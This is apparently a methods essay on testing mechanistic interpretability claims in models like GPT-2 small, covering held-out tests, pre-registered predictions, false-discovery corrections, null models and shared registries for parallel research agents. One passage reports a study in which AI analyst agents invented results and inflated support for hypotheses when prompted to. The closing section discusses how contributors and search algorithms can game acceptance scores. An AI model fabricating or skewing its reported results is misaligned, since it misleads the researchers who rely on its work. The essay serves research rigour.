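| Metric | Logit difference, averaged before dividing, with the fully ablated model as zero |
| Circuit size | Share of edges, with each node counted as all its outgoing edges |
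| Comparison | 100 random circuits of the same size |
| Spread | The middle half of the single-sentence scores, reported with the average |

Replacement inputs are easy to overlook, but they affect what the circuit has to do. Mueller and colleagues point out that if researchers replace a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is different from naming the recipient. The rule for scoring the model itself also needs to be specified, because published figures for GPT-2 small on IOI differ. MIB gives 92%, compared with the 99.3% and 79.7% mentioned earlier.

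If all contributors use the same settings, they will all miss the same things. With the settings above, no circuit would need to include the mechanism that makes the model expect a name. A project could reduce this risk by scoring every circuit under two or three replacement values and publishing all the results. This should take little extra computing time for small models, since Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics card. If a circuit scores well with averages and badly with zeros, people still have to decide whether the missing part belongs to the behaviour the contributor set out to explain.

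## Testing claims on inputs and interventions their authors did not use

Common settings make two scores comparable, but both will probably be too high if contributors measured them on the data they used to find their circuits. Suppose a contributor is looking for a head that attends to the recipient in two-name sentences, but each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads does so only by chance, half the time. If the contributor tests every head on the same 20 sentences, and the heads behave independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one will attend to the recipient in 16 or more. That head would be recorded as at least 80% accurate, but its accuracy would fall to about 50% on new sentences.

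Held-out data provide an independent test of a claim only if nobody used them to develop it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a common procedure in which researchers rank edges on one dataset, then keep the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness (generally at least 80%) on a held-out dataset. The circuit's score on the held-out dataset is then not an independent test, because researchers used that dataset to choose the circuit.

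Even an honestly obtained score may not show which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make arbitrarily different predictions about unseen data. To choose between them, someone has to run a test for which their predictions differ.

### Four kinds of held-out test

| What is new | Example for an IOI claim | What a pass supports |
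|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the same distribution | The original templates with unused names and objects | The first score was not just luck |
| Templates or tasks | Sentences that repeat both names | The claim covers more than the wording it came from |
| Interventions | Swaps that the contributor never tried | The explanation is right about what the components do |
| Models | The same sentences in Pythia-160M | The mechanism is not peculiar to one model |

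A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, MIB's private IOI sentences use new names and objects, so a good score on them is no evidence that a circuit would work on a different template.

### A protocol for recorded predictions

Researchers in other fields often register their analyses before they collect data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability researchers do the same. When a model's weights are public, however, a contributor who knows which intervention is coming can run it in seconds and then "predict" the result. The contributor should therefore commit to a way of making predictions before anyone chooses the tests:

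1. The contributor submits the claim record and a rule, ideally a short program, that gives a predicted result for any intervention within the claim's scope. They also state what will count as a hit. They can't change any of this later.
2. Someone who did not work on the claim, and gains nothing from the outcome, draws the test prompts and interventions and keeps them private.
3. This person applies the rule and records its predictions with a date, before running any of the interventions.
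4. They run the interventions, score the predictions and publish every result, including the misses.
5. They score simple baselines on the same tests.

The person holding the hidden set should also check that the model performs the behaviour on the chosen prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ranked the recipient above the giver only 57% of the time, compared with the 99.3% mentioned earlier, possibly because the prompts differed. If the model performs near chance on the hidden prompts, a circuit could fail there for reasons unrelated to the claim. Repeated submissions can also reveal what is in a hidden set, as a later section discusses.

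A prediction should count as correct only if it gets both the size and the direction of the effect right, because someone guessing the direction of three effects will get all three right one time in eight. Predicting a very wide range of sizes is also uninformative, so a project could score the average error instead of counting correct predictions. If the claim is a high-level algorithm, the share of correct predictions is its interchange-intervention accuracy on swaps that the contributor did not choose.

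The outliers described earlier make faithfulness ratios for single prompts a poor basis for scoring. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely bad ratios usually came from prompts on which the full model showed little of the behaviour.

The easiest baseline to beat is a prediction that nothing will change. A harder one is the average effect of the same intervention on other heads in the same layer. If the rule's average error is 0.30 and this baseline's is 0.32, the explanation has barely improved the prediction.

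Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared mechanisms with stronger baselines for predicting whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar prompts, such as IOI sentences with names from another language. They located the activations that carry a key variable on familiar prompts. Then they copied those activations from a new prompt into runs on familiar ones and measured how consistently the model gave the answer it had given on the new prompt. Across five tasks, this method beat predictions from the model's own confidence and from ordinary probes. It improved AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, by 13.84% on average. The method predicts whether the model will be right, so its success is only indirect evidence for a mechanism.

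A project needs a larger hidden set to detect rarer failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a formula for the number of independent samples required. With 1,282 samples, the 96th percentile of the measured errors has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the true 95th percentile. With 31,236 samples, the 99.95th percentile of the measured errors has a 99.9% chance of being at least as large as the true 99.9th percentile.

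### Three predictions for head 8.6

Head 8.6 in GPT-2 small is one of the S-Inhibition Heads, which attend to the second "John" and reduce the Name Movers' attention to that name. In an ordinary IOI sentence, the second "John" is both a repeated name and the name of the giver. One account is that head 8.6 attends to repeated names. A rival account is that it attends to the giver's name, whether or not that name is repeated. The thresholds below are invented.

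| Intervention | Repetition account | Giver account |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names | The Name Movers attend more to "John" | Same |
| Replace it with its output on the same sentence with Mary as the giver | They attend to "John" even more than after the replacement above | Same |
| Insert "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names repeat | The second "John" gets 35–65% of the head's attention to the two repeats | The second "John" gets at least 80% |

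A contributor who recorded predictions for only the two replacements could get both right with either account. The accounts predict different results for the inserted sentence, and a result of 70% would count against both.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports the result of the insertion, so it can no longer be used as a hidden test. Head 8.6 attended about equally to the two repeated names, as the repetition account predicts. But heads 7.3 and 7.9, also S-Inhibition Heads, attended mostly to the second "John". A contributor who had made the same prediction for all the S-Inhibition Heads would have been wrong about those two.

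### Searching for the worst inputs

A circuit that scores well on average on hidden prompts can still fail on a few of them. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such failures in the IOI, Docstring and Greater-than circuits. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and tried all one million pairs. For each pair, they ran the full model on the test prompt, then ran the circuit on the same prompt with all activations outside the circuit taken from the replacement prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions and examined the pairs where it was largest.

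They also drew a million pairs under the original studies' stricter rules. For IOI, these rules require both sentences in a pair to mention the same place and object.

| Circuit | Average, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Average, original pairing | Worst, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

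The IOI circuit did worst on the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them", which would fit the replacement sentence, where Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink. Components outside the circuit had evidently carried information that affects the answer. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this looser pairing, in which the place and object differ, because the published IOI mechanism does not depend on either. The circuit also failed under the original pairing, where it sometimes gave a high probability to the giver's name.

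Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. The researchers speculate that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight objects, so it can't show whether romance matters or just those particular words. Because the researchers noticed the pattern in their worst cases, it needs to be tested on held-out examples, perhaps with objects such as bouquets and love letters.

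For the Docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word was not in the test prompt. The Greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Those cases mostly involved years late in the century, such as 1694, which leave few valid answers.

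The weak model behaviour behind Wu and colleagues' extreme ratios can't explain these failures, because KL divergence doesn't divide by it.

### Whether circuits survive changed prompts

Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on sentences that repeat both names. The circuit's published algorithm discards repeated names and outputs the one that remains, so it has no name to output for these sentences. The tests used 200 prompts of each type, including a type in which "Mary" appears three times.

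| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit still worked, and it outperformed the full model. This was a side effect of the ablation. The circuit's Duplicate Token Heads receive information only from the second "John", because the researchers ablate the paths from every other name. The circuit can therefore suppress only "John", which is always the wrong answer. The full model also detects that "Mary" repeats and partly suppresses that name.

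A search for new circuits found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges for each additional "Mary". The extra edges greatly improved the match when the name appeared three times. When it appeared twice, they moved the result from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low, which is only slightly closer. So the evidence that the model reuses its heads is good, but the extended circuit is still incomplete.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a broader test on GPT-2 small and two models with seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from other variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs of circuits, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did,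 and in seven neither did. One task, in which the model must say what is in a given box, supplied 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions every time, but none of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small did.

At least one circuit for grammar seems more robust. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Swapping its activations between templates generally worked about as well as swapping them within one, although activations from the simplest template did not transfer to the others. The circuit also worked for 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs and for most of six changes to the sentence. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

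#### Different edges can do the same job

Some researchers compare the edges of two circuits instead of testing one circuit on the other's prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

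*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that low overlap between circuits isn't enough to conclude that they implement different mechanisms. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges but generally worked on one another's tokens. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The test could have missed accuracy differences below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, but it detected a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

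The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens, while Wu and colleagues changed the templates. Testing the circuits from one of Wu's template groups on prompts from the other would show whether the difference in edges matters.

### How to read a failure

A claim that fails a test may still be true, but it is most likely false if it fails on new inputs from its own distribution or wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention within its stated scope. Before rejecting it, a reviewer should check that the ablation hasn't distorted the result, as it did when the IOI circuit outperformed the full model.

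If the claim holds on its original inputs but fails on others, it may be too broad. The agreement claim, for instance, could exclude sentences with an adverb before the verb. But a contributor who adds an exception after every failure will end up with a claim that nothing can refute. A project could let contributors narrow a claim if it then tests the revised claim on a new hidden set.

A claim can also be true of only one of several mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what caused each head to attend where it did on individual IOI prompts. GPT-2's circuits fell into groups according to which name came first. Heads received different signals in different groups, which suggests that the model identifies the recipient in different ways. A difference in signals is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms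 than a difference in edges, because it concerns the information the heads use.

When a circuit fails on some prompts, the model may be using a second mechanism there, or the original claim may have been too broad. To distinguish these, researchers can look for a new circuit on the prompts where the old one failed, then test each circuit on the other's prompts. If neither works on the other's prompts, there are probably two mechanisms. If only one does, its mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

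Finding a circuit on prompts from two tasks mixed together can hide differences between the mechanisms behind each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that an arithmetic circuit in Llama scored −0.17 on the box task. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on held-out arithmetic prompts and 0.70 on held-out box prompts. A contributor who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might think one mechanism handled both tasks.

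A model can fail in a new setting even when the circuit under study is active there. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always failed at sums written in words when they did not use the circuit they use for numerals, and sometimes failed even when they did. A contributor could therefore predict failure when the circuit is not used more confidently than success when it is.

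### Other models

A claim about GPT-2 small applies only to that model, because another model can learn the same behaviour from different data and compute it differently. Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits in Pythia-160M varied with small changes in wording, whereas those in GPT-2 varied mainly with the order of the names. The Pythia result doesn't count against their finding about GPT-2.

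Transfer to another model is evidence that a claim is general, especially if the contributor predicted it. But "head 9.9" doesn't identify the corresponding head in a model with different weights, so the contributor has to specify how to find it before looking. The rule could be to take the head that most strongly raises the logit of whichever name it attends to. Without such a rule, the contributor could search hundreds of heads for one that looks similar. If the original claim was that language models in general solve indirect object identification this way, a failure in another model would refute it.

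## Correcting for many parallel searches and analysis choices

When 200 agents search the same network at once, findings due to luck can far outnumber real ones, even if every agent runs its tests correctly.

Suppose 200 agents each test 50 different components for an effect on some behaviour, for a total of 10,000 tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the component has no effect, and the agent reports a finding whenever p is below 0.05. Suppose also that 100 of the components have a real effect and that the tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real effect 80% of the time. The agents will report about 80 real effects, along with about 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 components that have no effect). About 86% of the 575 findings will therefore be false.

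On average, each agent would report about three findings, which wouldn't look suspicious. The problem becomes visible only when someone counts all the tests.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 tests and an overall level of 0.05, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.000005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. That is a strict goal for a shared project, which can probably tolerate a few mistakes if most of its accepted claims are right.

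The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. An analyst sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with (k/m) × q, where q is the target rate. The analyst then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit and accepts the first k findings. The table shows ten invented p-values and a target of 5%.

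| k | p-value | Limit (k/10 × 0.05) | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | No | No |

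The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four, even though the third is slightly above its own limit. Bonferroni would accept two, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept seven.

We can apply the same rules to the 200 agents if we assume that the real effects are equally strong and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Threshold | Real effects found | False findings | Share false |
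|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Bonferroni within each agent's 50 tests | 0.001 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg across all tests | About 0.00006 | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni across all tests | 0.000005 | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |

If each agent corrects only for its own tests, about a quarter of the project's findings are still false. Correcting across the whole project fixes this but misses most of the real effects. To find 80 real effects again, each test would need about 2.4 times as many prompts under Benjamini–Hochberg, or 3.7 times as many under Bonferroni. For a language model, this often requires only generating more sentences, whereas a medical study would have to recruit more patients.

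However, almost any component of a trained network probably has some small effect on the output, and a large enough sample will make that effect statistically significant. A project therefore also needs to compare the size of each effect with a stricter baseline than zero.

### Forking paths

These corrections are based on the number of tests that agents ran. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when researchers run a single analysis, if they choose its details after seeing the data. For example, a contributor might glance at a plot, notice that a head seems to matter only when the giver's name comes first, and test it only on those sentences. If the data had been different, they would have run a different test. With three replacement values, two directions of patching, two metrics and two sets of token positions,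 they could have run any of 24 defensible analyses on the same head.

The best-known measurement of how much such choices matter comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 independent teams the same dataset and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was active. The dataset contained brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. No two teams chose the same workflow. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the hypotheses, and was between roughly a fifth and two fifths for five of them. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues concluded that flexibility in analysis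 can substantially affect scientific conclusions.

The teams agreed more than these answers suggest. *Go Figure* highlights a less-cited result of the same study, that many of the teams' statistical maps were strongly correlated before the teams applied thresholds. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have arisen when teams turned similar evidence into a yes or a no. A shared record of mechanistic claims that stored only passes and failures could create the same kind of disagreement.

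AI agents also analyze the same data differently. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate, and let them make every other choice. None of the three datasets used was about interpretability. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs, for reasons such as invented results. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on one dataset even the direction of the effect varied.

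The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Depending on the dataset, agents told to look hard for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions to find support and 23% of those with neutral instructions, so it caught some but not all of the bias.

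One response is to run many defensible analyses and report them all, as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend. Agents make this easier, but *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that many poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects, and that people still have to interpret the results because there is no single correct set of analyses.

### How much a discovered circuit depends on data and settings

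*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this kind of variation in circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that did well on MIB, and with closely related methods. The experiments used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-than tasks.

They first changed only the prompts. In one experiment, they resampled the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. In others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different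 answers.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 edges each and an index of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because new data should normally vary at least as much. The resampling itself may cause some of the instability. The 15% error for paraphrases may also be too low, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and circuits for that task had errors of around 75% in one of the Llama models.

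Méloux and colleagues then held the data fixed and changed the settings: the method of estimating each edge's effect, the way of combining estimates across prompts (a sum or a median), and the replacement value. For Greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, their reference circuit had 28 edges. Changing both the replacement value and the way of combining estimates produced a circuit with 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the reference, which works out to three shared edges. Both circuits had an error of about 20%, so a contributor who reported either one could not have told from the error rate that the other existed.

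The other comparisons need more care. On IOI in the same model, two settings produced circuits with only one edge in common, but each circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Both were poor circuits, so their instability is weak evidence about good ones. The Jaccard index also penalises differences in size. Changing only the replacement value for Greater-than gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571 against the 28-edge reference circuit. This implies that the reference contained all 16 edges, so the two circuits didn't conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with quite different edges can perform the same function.

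Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With the fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 10% of the mean. That is precise enough for a strong edge, but an edge near the cutoff could easily be included in the circuit on one sample of prompts and excluded on the next.

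Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A project that adopted this rule should also report how often each edge appears. If 20 edges appear in every resample and 15 appear in only some, other contributors can build on the 20.

### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for testing so many areas.

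*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the random network, averaged the activations in each layer, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation and whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately applied no correction and expect that one would remove the correlations.

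A correction wouldn't solve the problem with the probe, because even a random network produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful". The probe finds a real difference, but training didn't create it. A null model, which is a system that resembles the original but lacks the claimed mechanism, is therefore a better comparison than random guessing.

To run such a test, a researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies. With T as the score, the p-value is

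p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as well, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.040. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero, which a limited number of copies could never justify. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.0099 for 100 copies.

With 100 random copies of BERT, the test reversed the conclusion about sentiment. Probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but they were not distinguishable from probes on the random copies in any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In the earlier geography example, when the researchers kept Pythia-160M's embeddings but randomised the later layers, the share of variation explained fell from about 45% to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers raised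 it slightly, and by the last layer the gap between the trained and randomised versions was far larger than chance would explain. So the network adds something, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

A contributor can choose a null model to match the claim. Randomising one layer tests whether that layer's training matters, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the mechanism appeared late in training. Beating any of these null models shows only that the real network differs from it. Several incompatible explanations may fit that difference equally well, and no statistical correction removes that ambiguity.

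#### The number of draws

Correcting for more tests lowers the p-value threshold, so a null model needs more random draws to reach it. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 components at the 0.05 level sets the threshold at 0.000005, so B must be about 200,000. A project could use each random network to test all 10,000 components, but at one minute per network the draws would still take 139 days on one machine.

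Benjamini–Hochberg is less demanding if many findings are strong. If 100 of the 10,000 components beat every random network, their p-value limit is 100/10,000 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and 1,999 draws are enough. With only 100 draws, no component can pass unless at least 1,981 of them beat every random network.

Researchers can save computation by first screening all the components, then using new prompts to test only those that pass. If 50 pass, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.001 requires 999 draws. Alternatively, researchers can pool the random scores from all components, so that 100 networks supply a million scores. Pooling assumes that all the components would behave alike in a random network, which is doubtful for heads in different layers.

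### Knockoffs for learned features

Knockoffs give every feature its own imitation, which avoids the need for thousands of random networks. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-70M to find those associated with whether a film review was positive.

The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. For each of these he generated a knockoff, an artificial feature designed to have the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the review's sentiment. He trained one classifier on all 1,024 and calculated

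W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method chooses the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q at 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

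The guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distribution as normal, although sparse features are inactive on most inputs by design. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges the approximation in the abstract but claims in the list of contributions that the method doesn't assume normality. If the approximation is poor, the actual false discovery rate could be above 10%.

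Enkhbayar also describes the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false findings among the selected features but not the number of real ones missed. He acknowledges that a selected feature is associated with sentiment but that the model may not use it. A project could still use knockoffs to choose which features to intervene on.

### Controlling false discoveries as claims arrive

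Benjamini–Hochberg and knockoffs need all the results at once, but a shared project receives claims continuously and other contributors may want to build on them immediately. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software for AI research agents that uses LORD, a method for deciding on each claim as it arrives.

LORD works like a budget. Each test spends some of it and each discovery earns some back. The threshold for test number t is

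αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋τ over the times τ of earlier discoveries)

Here α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ values are a decreasing sequence that adds up to 1. In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
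| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The threshold rises after each discovery and then falls again. A claim with a p-value of 0.002 would have passed as test 2 but failed as test 3, so contributors with equally good evidence could get different decisions because of their place in the queue.

Sargsyan's software makes it impossible to run a test without updating the budget. It also fixes the statistical test in advance and passes the agent's code only the data meant for exploration. A separate sandbox removes the validation files altogether, but the current release doesn't connect it to the main program. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a threshold of 0.05. The target was 5%, so the method was probably stricter than necessary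 and may have missed real effects.

The guarantee requires valid p-values and thresholds that depend only on past results. The p-values of tests with no real effect must also be independent of the others. Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own validation data, and a project could do the same by generating new prompts for each claim. But if contributors compare their claims with the same 100 random networks, the p-values will not be independent, even with new prompts. The software also requires tests to run one at a time, so 200 agents working in parallel would have to take turns or use a version that allows overlapping tests.

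### What a shared registry must log

All of these corrections require knowing how many tests were run. If the 200 agents register only their 575 findings and don't log the other 9,425 tests, every p-value in the registry is below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the largest p-value with 575/575 × 0.05 = 0.05, so it accepts the entire list. The findings would be reported with a false discovery rate of 5%, even though 86% of them are false.

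A registry could instead make tests run through its own software, as Sargsyan's does, so that it logs them whether or not the agent likes the result. It would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The claim, planned test and main metric, with a date | Shows which choices came before the results |
| Every test, including failed and abandoned ones | Gives the number of tests to correct for |
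| The prompts used for exploring and for testing | Shows whether the test data were new |
| Code, settings tried and random seeds | Lets others look for forking paths |
| The null model and number of draws | Determines the smallest possible p-value |
| Effect size, its uncertainty and the p-value | Lets others compare results on either side of a threshold |
| The agent's base model, instructions and transcript | Shows which results may depend on one another |

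*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to choose one main metric before an experiment and to report the other metrics even when the results are unflattering. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose the prompts they give to AI analysts as routinely as they share code and data.

A fixed form won't capture every analysis choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analysis decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from agents didn't fit their list of categories, and that at least one of these decisions changed a conclusion. The registry should therefore keep the full code and transcripts. An AI auditor could search them for undeclared tests, although the auditor in that study had to read complete transcripts and still passed some biased runs.

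Agents can still explore freely if they treat their 575 findings as suggestions and test each once on new prompts. With the same power and threshold, about 64 real effects and 25 false ones will pass, which cuts the false share from 86% to 28%. The project then needs to correct for only 575 tests instead of 10,000.

#### Agents built on the same model

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks if the agents share a base model, data or code. Suppose all 200 agents test the same 50 components on the same prompts with the same method. Two or three components with no effect will pass by chance, and all 200 agents will report them. A reader who assumes the agents worked independently will count 200 confirmations of each mistake.

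Krishnamachari calls this error pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they are not. His example is a researcher who simulates a million network packets in one run and claims a sample size of a million. Even if the correlation between the results of every pair of agents is only 0.1, averaging 200 results is only about as informative as averaging ten independent ones (200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 9.6).

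Dependence between tests can also invalidate a correction. Benjamini–Hochberg is reliable when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works for any dependence, but for 10,000 tests it divides the target false discovery rate by about 9.8, so a 5% target becomes roughly 0.5%. Bonferroni works for any dependence without adjustment.

Bertran and colleagues found that agents sharing a base model still reached different conclusions, so a project shouldn't count them as one observation either. It could group results by base model, dataset and code, and estimate from the logs how often agents within a group make the same mistake. Agreement between groups would be stronger evidence than agreement within one, but models from different companies may have learned the same analysis habits from the same published papers.

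## Keeping acceptance scores from being gamed

Statistical corrections deal with claims that pass a test by luck. A claim can also pass because a contributor or a search algorithm has found what raises the score. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to raise it. An acceptance gate, which admits a claim to the shared record if its score is above a threshold, gives contributors that reason. If the threshold is 80% faithfulness, anything that raises a claim's faithfulness score helps the contributor, whether or not it improves the explanation.

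### Luck, optimisation and intent

Scores can mislead even if every contributor is honest. For example, 1,000 contributors might each submit one circuit. The circuits' true faithfulness averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and measuring it on a limited sample of prompts adds an error with the same standard deviation. If the true scores and the errors are normally distributed and the acceptance threshold is 80%, about 79 circuits pass. Their measured scores average 86%, but their true scores average 73%, and only about 14 of the 79 have true scores above 80%. Using four times as many prompts would halve the measurement error. About 37 circuits would then pass, and 17 of them would have true scores above 80%.

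Automated methods make gaming worse because they search for high scores directly. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains directions so that swapping the activations along them between runs produces the output the proposed algorithm predicts, which is also what interchange-intervention accuracy measures. If a flaw in the score lets a wrong explanation score well, the search is likely to find one, even if nobody intended it.

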